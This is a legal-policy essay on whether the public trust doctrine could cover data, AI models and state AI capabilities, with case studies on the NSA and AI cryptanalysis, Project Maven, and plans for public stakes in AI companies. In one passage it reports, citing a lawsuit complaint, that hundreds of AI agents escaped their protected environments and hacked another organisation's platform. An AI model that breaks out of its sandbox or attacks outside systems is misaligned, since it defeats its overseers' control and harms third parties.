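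Unlike water, data is a nonrival good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Huq replies that the trust protects things that private owners might spoil, whether or not they can run out. In his view, private control of data spoils society by increasing inequality and damaging democracy. That stretches the doctrine a long way, since a trust that guards against inequality could also cover banks and television stations. The Chicago harbour is a better example for his argument. A few more ships would not have used it up, and Field objected to the grant because one company would have controlled everyone's access.

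Huq argues that a city could create the trust without compensating the firms. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its white pages, because nobody can copyright facts. Huq infers that firms do not own the facts they collect about people and so would lose no property. But copyright is only one kind of property. Huq acknowledges that trade secret law can affect who may use data, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. His inference also creates a problem for the trust, because if nobody owns facts, it isn't clear how a city can. A legislature could perhaps create a new right over them, but the public's claim would then date only from that statute.

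### City experiments and the trustee's duties

According to Huq, cities around the world have already "halfway implemented" such a trust. The company that runs Barcelona's bike-share scheme has to hand over its data on how people use the bikes, and residents can debate what to do with it on an online platform called Decidim. Since January 2019, New York has required Uber and Lyft to report the time, place, route and fare of each trip and what the driver earned. The city uses the data to study traffic and enforce a minimum wage. The Silicon Valley Regional Data Trust combines records from schools, benefits agencies and child protection offices so researchers can learn why some students fail.

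These schemes show that a city can obtain valuable data and use it for the public. They are weaker evidence that a city can hold data in trust, because Huq mentions no rule that stops the city from selling the data or lets residents sue over bad management. He also concedes that New York has no title to the trip records.

Under his full proposal, a company would have to accept conditions before it used data in the trust. It might have to follow privacy rules, pay part of its profits into a fund for residents, or stop using street images to train facial recognition systems. It might also have to produce something for the public, such as warnings of disease outbreaks. An official such as the attorney general would act as trustee. The trustee could demand that companies account for their use of the data, take it back, seek fines and, in extreme cases, try to have a firm dissolved. Residents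 could also sue.

A government that owned everyone's location data might use it to follow people. Huq would guard against this by leaving the data on the companies' computers. The public would own it in law, but the police and other officials would gain no new access. But his plan for enforcing the trust weakens this safeguard. He suggests that a local data trustee might have "the exclusive ability to access the data", and he wants the trustee to be a state official. A trustee needs some way to check what companies are doing, since Judge Collins held in the North Carolina fisheries case that a trustee must monitor the trust property. Letting an auditor inspect logs of how companies use the data, but not the data itself, would be safer.

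### The data governments already hold

Huq offers the restrictions on tax and social security records as a model for preventing state abuse. *The Structural Law of Data* (Fahey and Castro Fernandez, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that American law controls government data well. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House office that Elon Musk led in practice, sought access to dozens of sensitive federal databases without citing any legal authority. That March, President Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to all their unclassified records so that the officials could look for waste and fraud.

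Bridget Fahey, a law professor, and Raul Castro Fernandez, a computer scientist, call data an "instrument of power", meaning that governments use it to achieve their ends, as they do money, land and weapons. They find that American law controls money much more tightly than it controls data.

| | Federal money | Federal data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | Officials need Congress's approval to spend it | Officials may generally gather and use it unless a law forbids them |
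| Who allocates it | Generalists, who weigh one use against another | Specialists, including procurement and IT staff |
| Who looks after it | The Treasury | Each agency separately |
| How it moves between agencies | Under central rules | Through one-off deals between agencies |
| Public accounts | Regular and standardised | Patchy |

Nobody has a full list of the data the federal government holds. Over twenty-five years, agencies have published more than 6,200 notices about databases of personal records, but many intelligence, policing and statistical databases are exempt. Fahey and Castro Fernandez propose keeping detailed records of where data comes from and what agencies do with it. They also propose technical escrow systems to control how agencies share it.

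A public trust could fill a gap that privacy rights leave. The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, limits how the government collects data but not what it does with data it obtained lawfully. A trustee would have duties after collection as well. But a trustee cannot manage property it cannot list, so the government would have to account for the data before the trust could do much. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues for another alternative to individual rights, in which democratic institutions govern data. Those institutions would not need title to the data.

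### An argument for AI models

Huq's argument is about data, not the models that companies train on it. No known court decision or law review article applies the public trust doctrine to AI models, though one may exist. The closest known source is *The Legal Argument*, part of an unsigned manifesto that AI Commons dates to March 2026. The group claims more than 45 partners on six continents.

The manifesto claims that AI training has made the structure of human knowledge "computationally explicit", and that no single generation may alienate this structure because none created it alone. It overstates the law when it says that no government or private actor can alienate trust resources, because Field let states grant parcels of lakebed for piers. It also lists the atmosphere as settled trust property, which American courts dispute. The manifesto leaves unclear whether the trust would hold the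 training data, the finished models or human knowledge in general.

A more careful argument for putting frontier models in trust would have five premises:

1. Whoever holds a frontier model has power over everyone else.
2. Its makers built it from knowledge that people share.
3. The state has title to the model, or a sovereign duty over it.
4. A state that leaves the model in private hands has in effect alienated it.
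5. A public trust is the right remedy.

A state can regulate a dangerous product without claiming to own it, so the argument for a trust depends especially on the claims about title and alienation.

### Power over everyone

A lawsuit from November 2026 collects much of the evidence that frontier models put outsiders at risk. Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco to halt further development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July and hacked another organisation's platform. It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly"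 at about 25 per cent.

*AI as commons* focuses instead on economic power, comparing control of data, computing and expertise with historical control of the means of production. This is closer to Field's concern about private control of Chicago's harbor.

But the railroad would have had the only outer harbour, whereas several companies have frontier models. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) predicts that basic models will eventually do everything most people need, so the leaders' advantage will matter less. Models also go out of date quickly, so a state that put a particular one in trust might soon be holding something nobody wanted.

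The best reply is that the trust could cover whichever models are at the frontier at a given time, much as North Carolina's trust protects fish stocks rather than individual fish. This works reasonably well for a duty to supervise but badly for a ban on sale, because a company might not know whether its next model was trust property until it had trained and tested it. Competition also does little to protect people from models they never use. If three companies have models that can break into hospital computers, patients are in more danger than if only one does. That is a strong reason to regulate the models, but states can do that without holding them in trust, as they do with explosives.

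### Shared knowledge

The idea that AI models belong partly to everyone has wide appeal. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders uses this idea to defend a bill that would give the public half of the leading AI companies. According to Stasenko, who helped develop an open dataset for AI training, Pope Leo XIV has placed AI infrastructure, data and algorithms under the "universal destination of goods", the Catholic teaching that God intends the goods of the earth for all people.

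Depending on shared knowledge does not by itself make something public property. A medical textbook draws on centuries of shared knowledge, and its author still owns the copyright. AI companies also contribute a good deal to their models. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, attributes progress in AI to better data curation, heavy spending on computing, management techniques and technical know-how. Locke's theory would therefore give the companies a claim alongside the public's. The theory might justify giving the public a share of the profits, as Huq proposes for personal data, but it does not explain why nobody may sell the model.

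The fact that models are man-made, unlike natural lakes and seashores, is a less serious objection than it looks. Roman theatres and Futala Lake were man-made too, although the lake at least resembles nature. Huq points out that Chicago's lakebed owed its value to the investments people had made beside it. A more serious objection is that a private company made the model.

There is a stronger case for a different kind of trust, one that covers shared knowledge. Huang and Siddarth (2023) warn in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that AI models may degrade the public data they depend on. If programmers ask a chatbot for help instead of posting on a public forum, for example, the forum gets fewer new answers. Public data can therefore deteriorate even though copying it uses nothing up. On this account, the web would be the trust property, like Mono Lake, and developers could keep their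 models, as Los Angeles kept its aqueduct.

### Title and compensation

A state has no title to a privately trained frontier model, so supporters of applying the doctrine to one would have to rely on a sovereign trust. A sovereign trust fits a model badly because, unlike a landowner with a river, the company that trains the model controls it from the start.

American law protects that control mainly through trade secrets. Musser explains that model weights lack the human authorship that copyright requires, and that patents fit only some AI inventions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a company gave the government to register a pesticide, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. A regulation that wipes out all of a property's economic value may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts weigh the loss of value, the owner's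 reasonable expectations when investing, and whether the regulation resembles an outright seizure.

Courts have seldom applied these rules to trade secrets, so nobody can be sure how they would treat weights. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One of the two judges in the majority thought publishing a secret destroyed all its value, while the other relied on the weighing test.

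In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish general information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any trade secret. The company appealed. A trust that gave the state title to a model would interfere with the company's property far more than that law.

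A state might copy a model's weights and leave the company with its own copy, but it might still owe compensation. Monsanto still had its data too, and the Court held that the government owed compensation if it used the data to approve competitors' products after promising secrecy. Ruddy's argument about takings doesn't remove this risk, because the public's right in an existing model would be newer than the company's.

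Supporters' best reply to the taking objection is to apply the trust only to future models. A legislature could announce that anyone who trains a model above a certain size does so subject to a public right. Investors would then have the kind of warning that *Arnold v. Mundy* gave to later buyers of New Jersey oyster beds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* reaches a related conclusion, that due process requires the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. However, Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether a state may make a company give up its trade secrets in return for a licence.

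The state could also pay compensation. Musser recommends settling the amount by arbitration, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. But Blueprint for Free Speech puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. Much of that comes from businesses other than AI models, but even a small part would be a large bill for a state. Courts sometimes excuse the government from paying in an emergency, and they give it more freedom when it protects public health. Those exceptions might cover a dangerous model during a crisis, but they are a poor basis for permanent ownership.

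### Whether the state has given anything away

Illinois granted away a lakebed, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not get their frontier models from a state. Supporters of applying the doctrine to these models can call private ownership alienation only if they treat the state's failure to claim the models as a grant.

The North Carolina fisheries ruling gives some support to the argument that AI models could be trust property, because the judge found a breach of trust even though the state had sold nothing. But the state already had a duty to look after the fish. Whether it has any duty to claim privately made models is still in dispute.

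The argument is stronger for things that companies receive from the state. If a state gave one company the exclusive, permanent right to train models on thirty years of public hospital records, that would resemble the Chicago grant, and a court could reasonably ask what other researchers and patients had lost. An irrevocable lease of a public supercomputer would raise the same question. In both cases, the trust would limit the grant but not turn the finished model into public property.

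### What a trust would add

Sax thought trust property should stay open to the public. That suits a beach better than a model that can break into computers, because once someone publishes the weights, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A trustee could keep the weights secret and let people send questions to the model, much as people may sail on a lake but not drain it. Outsiders could still imitate the model cheaply. According to Musser, they can train a smaller model to recreate its behaviour just by observing its inputs and outputs. But a copy is of little use without computing power, so a trustee might do better to control the computers.

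Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that nationalising AI badly could politicise models, protect favoured firms and turn AI into a tool of surveillance. A trust would address some of these risks, because it binds the state as well as the company and citizens can enforce it. Leaving the model weights with the company, as Huq would leave personal data, would also keep them away from officials. But the public would then still depend on the company's security, and the trustee would do much the same work as a regulator.

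Huq replies that ordinary regulation lacks continuing supervision, but some regulators do provide it. California's water board, for example, can supervise water rights for decades. A trust differs from regulation in that the state may not simply abandon it. That advantage is small if an ordinary statute creates the trust, because a later legislature can repeal the statute. A constitutional amendment would be more durable but harder to pass.

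A government that mainly wants people to have access to AI could build its own. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) proposes AI tools that are affordable for everyone and subject to public control. Building public AI would avoid the taking problem because private companies would keep their models, but it would do little to make those models safer.

The groups that sued in November 2026 used California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute about business practices, rather than the public trust doctrine, even though the state lets any member of the public sue over harm to a trust. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the groups call unlawful, including using AI systems to improve AI systems (recursive self-improvement) and developing superintelligence. No defendant had responded by 13 November, the day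 after the groups filed.

Their choice of law is only weak evidence that a trust claim would fail, because lawyers tend to avoid untested theories when they have another option. The Unfair Competition Law does suit their goals, since they can use it to challenge what the companies do without proving that the public owns anything. If they won a trust claim instead, the trustee might still decide to continue developing the models.

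### A trustee for all of humanity

Illinois held its harbour for the people of Illinois, and an American trustee of a frontier model would presumably hold it for Americans. But people all over the world wrote the text that companies use for training, and could suffer if a model caused a disaster. A loyal national trustee might feel bound to use the model to benefit its own citizens at foreigners' expense. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* adds that customers' trust in an AI company depends partly on its home country, and that public ownership would probably affect that trust too.

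International law has a doctrine with a wider beneficiary, under which the deep seabed is the "common heritage of mankind". The doctrine is often credited to a 1967 speech at the United Nations by Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea applied it to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, but countries have never agreed on everything it requires. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* identifies three core commitments: no country may claim sovereignty over the territory, its use should benefit humanity at least slightly, and that use must be peaceful.

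The article proposes clarifying the doctrine by borrowing from the American public trust. Countries would decide what the trust holds, who benefits, who manages it and how the beneficiaries can enforce it. For AI, the trust might hold models above a certain level of capability for the whole of humanity. The trustee could be an international body, like the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed. Governments could bring claims against the trustee on their people's behalf.

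This is the best reply to the objection about national trustees, but it would be very hard to put into practice. The deep seabed lies outside every country, whereas AI companies and their computers are inside particular countries that would have to give up some control. The seabed principle was also easier to agree on because countries did so in the 1970s, long before commercial mining was close, when few companies had investments to lose. Even with similarly early timing, no spacefaring nation has joined the 1979 agreement that declares the moon common heritage. A national trustee could more easily accept a limited duty to foreigners, such as not releasing a model that endangers them.

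### Datasets, text, computers and weights

"AI" is too broad a category for deciding what a state should hold in trust, because the tests for a trust good give different results for four things that go into a frontier model or come out of its training.

| | Government datasets | Text scraped from the web | Computing power | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it gain value as more people use it? | Often | Often | Usually not, because users compete for it | Sometimes, but misuse can grow too |
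| Could a private holder shut people out? | Yes, with an exclusive licence | From some collections | Yes, when supply is short | Yes, though rival models limit its power |
| Could the public get too little for it? | Yes | Authors could | Yes, if the state sells its own machines cheaply | Yes, if the state paid for the training |
| Would a transfer remove a power that later governments need? | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly | It depends what the model can do |
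| Does the state own it, or does the public already have a right in it? | The state usually controls it | Many authors have copyright | The state owns only public machines | The state owns only models it trained or bought |

Government datasets are the strongest candidates for trust property. Court records, for example, have no substitute, and one lawyer's reading them doesn't leave less for anyone else. Huq and Clopton argue that information from the federal courts is a public asset and should not be only a source of profit for a few data firms. A trust could forbid exclusive licences while letting any number of companies train models on the records. Tax and medical files need different treatment because the public benefits from research on them but not from being able to read them.

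Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure* describes another approach, a proposal for libraries to govern a European collection of digitised books for AI training. The books would remain available to many developers, and the libraries would not need any claim over the models that companies trained on them.

Scraped text is harder to treat as trust property, because the web has millions of authors, many of whom hold copyright. If a state declared their work trust property, it could take something from the people it meant to help. Requiring companies to keep records would be less intrusive. AI Commons' *What Must Be Built* (2026) estimates that over 70 per cent of widely used AI training datasets omit licensing information, and calls for machine-readable records of origin and consent. Some developers already avoid the problem by choosing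 their sources. Stasenko's company, Pleias, built an open dataset of two trillion tokens (words and word fragments) from permissibly licensed material.

Stasenko also argues that open data without public computing power mostly feeds private systems. Computing power is the scarcest of the four in the ordinary sense, because a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. In this it resembles a dock or a radio frequency. A state could hold its own supercomputers in trust and lease time on them to universities and companies, provided it could end the leases. But private data centres are ordinary property, and seizing one would much more clearly be a taking than regulating a trade secret would.

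Weights that a private company trained are the weakest candidate for trust property, because the state has no title to them and competing models exist. A state would have title to a model it trained itself, and a trust might then forbid officials to give one company exclusive control of it. Selling an old model might do little harm to later governments, since they could train a better one. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give no one exclusive control, but it would be a more serious decision because no later government could take them back.

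## AI capabilities that touch a state's own powers

A narrower argument relies on the state's power to govern, since a state has no title to a privately trained model. If a state cannot contract away its police power, perhaps it also cannot let private firms control the means of using its basic powers, such as defending the country, gathering intelligence and enforcing the law. The argument would apply to particular AI capabilities, such as breaking codes or picking military targets. Companies could still own their models and sell the models' other capabilities.

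No known court decision adopts this argument, and its weakest step is the move from legal authority to practical means. Mississippi needed only legal authority to ban lotteries. An intelligence agency that can't read foreign messages without a company's model still has its full legal authority. Justice Field's reasoning gives the argument some support, because he treated owning the bed of a harbour as part of governing the harbour. Supporters could say the same of a model that an army cannot fight without. Opponents could answer, as Justice Shiras did, that the state can still regulate the owner. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, the US president can make companies fill defence orders ahead of other orders. It is much less clear that the president could use the act to make an AI company retrain a model for a purpose it objects to.

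Supporters also have to explain how a state can give up a capability that private firms invented. Their best answer is that a state can fail in its duty through neglect, an argument that succeeded in North Carolina's fisheries case. A government that lets its experts leave and its computers age may come to rely on a company without formally giving up any of its powers.

### Could the state take the function back?

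Suppose an intelligence agency pays an AI company to look for flaws in a hostile army's codes. If the agency chooses which codes to attack and could hand the work to its own mathematicians or another company next month, it is buying a service. If it chooses the codes but nobody else could do the work for two years, it depends on the company. If the company can also refuse particular targets or stop work at any time, the agency has given up control, because it needs the company's consent to do its job.

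A useful test is revocability, meaning whether the state could take the function back and how soon. The right to cancel a contract is not enough. When Illinois cancelled the railroad's grant, the lakebed was still there, whereas a government that cancels its contract for a model running on the company's computers no longer has a model to run. To take the function back, it would need trained staff, a second supplier, or a copy of the model weights and enough computing power to use them.

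How quickly a state needs to restore a function depends on how long it can manage without it. Losing missile warning for six hours could be a disaster, whereas going six months without software that drafts tax letters is a nuisance.

Much of modern government would fail a strict version of the test, since few states could quickly replace their suppliers of microchips or electricity. The Mono Lake ruling suggests a milder version, in which a state could rely on one AI company but would have to keep reviewing that reliance and reduce it where it reasonably can.

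### Fissile material

The United States once made the government the only lawful owner of a dangerous material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. Private owners received a right to "just compensation", and the commission could let them keep the material in their laboratories.

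Congress said in the act that the bomb's military importance was obvious, but that nobody could yet tell how atomic energy would change civilian life. It therefore put defence and security ahead of every other aim. Public ownership also cost little, because the government had made nearly all of the material during the war.

| Year of the law | Who could own fissile material | Who could own a power reactor |
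|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The government | The government |
| 1954 | The government, which could lease it to licensed companies | Companies with a licence |
| 1964 | Companies with a licence | Companies with a licence |

In 1954 Congress wanted private industry to develop nuclear power, so it let companies own reactors but kept the fuel under government ownership. By 1964 electricity companies were starting to order reactors on commercial terms. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, passed that year, let them own the fuel too, so they, rather than taxpayers, would pay to keep a stock of it. Supporters thought the government could protect the public by licensing the fuel without owning it.

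The government kept a good deal of control. A company still needed a licence to possess or transfer the material, and nobody could privately own a nuclear weapon. The government also kept the power of "recapture" created by the 1954 act. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the government can enter a licensed plant and take the material back, paying for any damage it causes.

Supporters of state control can cite this history as a case in which Congress decided that a technology was too dangerous for ordinary ownership and offered to pay for what it took. It is a poor precedent for a public trust, because Congress gave up the government's exclusive title eighteen years later without having to show that it was allowed to. The power of recapture is more useful for AI, since it allowed private ownership while giving the state a way to get the material back. But uranium fuel sits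 in a known building, and taking it leaves the owner without any, whereas seizing one copy of a model's weights leaves the other copies in place.

The 1946 act also restricted information about making bombs and fissile material from the moment anyone produced it, even a private person working alone. In 1979 the government used the successor to this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

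### Code-breaking

AI models are quickly changing the mathematics of codes, which the Atomic Energy Act does not cover. Encryption protects bank details and private messages because reading them without the key requires solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve fast enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's models to find two shortcuts. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

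On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, issued a statement with two other US government offices. They warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

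In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected systems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

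How far the government tried to slow this research is disputed. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to halt the work and to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The joint statement announced no pause.

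On 7 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering "sweeping restrictions" on AI-powered cryptography work (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). According to the same report, these could include requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the government a first look at findings, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The next day the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The evidence that it asked for one therefore comes from anonymous sources, though more than one news organisation has them.

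The argument from state powers supports a first look much better than a pause. No government can take back a mathematical discovery, and the companies point out that these weaknesses "have always existed". But a government can lose the ability to find such weaknesses itself, or to learn of them before its enemies do. A first look would help preserve that ability. A pause would leave the government knowing less about its own codes, unless it could continue the research alone.

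The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research, though she welcomes careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would weaken the grounds for that trust. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, have an interest in avoiding restrictions.

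The companies' account supports her second point. If two of them separately found weaknesses within months, a third developer probably could too. But delay can be valuable even when it prevents nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and small firms will surely take longer. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would at least leave less to steal. Goldwasser's case is therefore stronger against lasting restrictions than against a pause of a few months, provided the companies first tell defenders what they have found.

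### Whether the NSA could be a loyal trustee

If the government held code-breaking capabilities in trust, the NSA would be the obvious agency to manage them. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous capabilities of this kind. But the NSA also uses weaknesses in encryption to spy, and the same encryption often protects both the people it spies on and the people it works for.

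The NSA's record gives reason for concern. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe how the agency undermined Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The flaw made encrypted messages easy to decrypt. The standard came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that much of the world relies on for secure methods. The public learned what the NSA had done only in 2013, from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

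In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies found and kept them secret so that it could exploit them. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. If it did, he argues, disclosing them earlier could have spared the country a rushed and expensive change of encryption.

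The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for spying. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded that the NSA held only dozens of undisclosed software flaws. That number is reassuring, but it is an outsider's estimate from ten years ago. Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, and one such attack could expose far more people than a typical software bug.

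A private trustee who profits from the trust without permission is disloyal. The NSA's position is different because it spies on behalf of the same public it is supposed to protect. It has to choose between two interests of one beneficiary, as a loyal trustee may sometimes have to do. But the agency sees the value of keeping a security flaw secret every day, while a hospital that loses patients' records to the same flaw may never learn why. The agency is therefore likely to overvalue secrecy, even if everyone in it is honest.

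When a trustee has a conflict of interest, private trust law usually requires the trustee to tell the beneficiaries and get their consent, or to ask a court. The public cannot consent to keeping a flaw secret if it doesn't know the flaw exists. The nearest practical substitute for consent is Soghoian's proposal to include people from outside the intelligence agencies in these decisions. A separate trustee could decide what to disclose, with technical advice from the NSA.

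The events of December count slightly in the agency's favour, since VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. They count only slightly because a flaw that two companies already know about is worth much less as a secret. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Nobody can hold a trustee to account for a decision that stays secret. North Carolina's anglers could prove their case because they could question officials about the state's own data.

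### Maven and the war with Iran

Choosing whom to kill in a war is one of a state's most basic powers. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with machine learning. Google worked on the project but, after employees protested, announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. Other companies continued the work, so at that stage the Pentagon could buy the service elsewhere. Palantir, a data company, later built the system that the US military uses to combine intelligence and identify targets.

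In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

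Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude contributed to the Minab strike. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude had played, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision.

That final decision is important, but it is weak evidence of control unless the person has time to question the recommendation. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers work at once and planners can prepare targets in advance, so someone may have spent longer on the school. Old intelligence and ignored warnings would also be the government's failures. The strike is strong evidence that a state can use such a system badly, but much weaker evidence that a private company had taken over the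 state's power.

A dispute from the same week is a better test of revocability. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. The government could cancel the contract at once but evidently expected replacing the model to take much longer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military within about a day, which suggests that the Pentagon depended more on having an advanced model than on having Claude specifically.

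Critics of the argument from state powers can reply that governments have always bought weapons from private makers. The US Army bought Colt's revolvers in the nineteenth century, and Lockheed Martin builds American fighter jets today, yet no one concludes that the country has given away its power to wage war. This is a strong reply to the claim that private manufacture is itself the problem, but it is weaker against a model that the maker continues to run, because the maker can switch it off, which Colt could not do with a revolver it had sold. In 2022 Elon Musk limited what Ukraine's forces could do in wartime by refusing a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

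The difference is one of degree, since a modern jet also needs its maker's software and spare parts. A supplier's right to refuse can also protect the public. A company could refuse to assist with mass surveillance, for example, and a trust that required the state to control every means of using its powers would remove that check. Supporters of such a trust could answer that legislators and courts should set the limits on surveillance, and that a company can drop its own restrictions at any time.

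### What the US government may not outsource

American law already limits what the federal government may hand to contractors. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office gives examples, including combat, commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and controlling criminal prosecutions.

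The rule mainly concerns who exercises discretion. A contractor may collect facts, lay out options and recommend one, but an official must make the decision. Under the 2011 letter, the official's decision is not enough if the contractor's work is so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that the official has no real choice. An officer who approves a contractor's list of targets therefore complies with the rule only if he could realistically reject some of them.

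This rule is hard to apply to AI because it was written with people in mind. If a contractor's employee chooses the targets, the government has plainly outsourced the decision. But if a soldier gets the same targets from a contractor's model, a lawyer could argue that the model is a tool and that the government has outsourced nothing. Applying the letter's test of real choice to software as well as people would close this gap.

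The letter also covers "critical functions", which an agency must be able to perform to control its own mission. Contractors may do some of this work, but the agency has to keep enough capable staff. This requirement comes close to a revocability test, although it sets no time limit for taking the work back. The policy is also easier to abandon than a trust, because a later administration can withdraw the letter and citizens have no right to sue under it.

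The US Constitution sets a looser limit. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency rely on a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund, partly because the agency kept the final say. Israel's Supreme Court went much further in 2009, when it struck down, by eight votes to one, a law that would have let a private company run a prison, even though the state would have supervised the company. It held that putting prisoners under the power of a profit-seeking business violates their rights to liberty and dignity. Because that reasoning rests on prisoners' rights, it could apply more readily to an AI system that decides whom to detain than to one that breaks codes.

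## Public ownership plans for AI compared with a public trust

In 2026 several American politicians and writers proposed that the public should own some or all of the leading AI companies. Their plans do not rely on the public trust doctrine, although some of them use the word "trust". The doctrine suggests four questions to ask of each plan: whether the owner could later sell its stake, who may sue, whether anything protects later generations, and who controls the technology, as distinct from the profits. The answers distinguish the plans better than the size of the public's stake does.

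### Half the stock of the largest companies

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year would pay a one-time tax in stock, issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would get half of every class of share, so founders could not hand over only shares with few votes and keep those with many. If the company issued more stock later, it would owe the government a matching amount.

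The tax would cover the makers of frontier models, as well as companies that run AI data centres, make the chips for them or build advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business.

The bill calls AI "a public resource" built on humanity's collective intelligence, which is close to the claim that AI models are already trust property. It does not need that claim, because it relies on Congress's power to tax. In support of a tax paid in stock, LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells to rebuild the oyster beds of the Chesapeake Bay. The case supports collecting a tax in something other than money. But the stock would carry votes, and a court might think that acquiring half the control of a company goes beyond collecting a tax.

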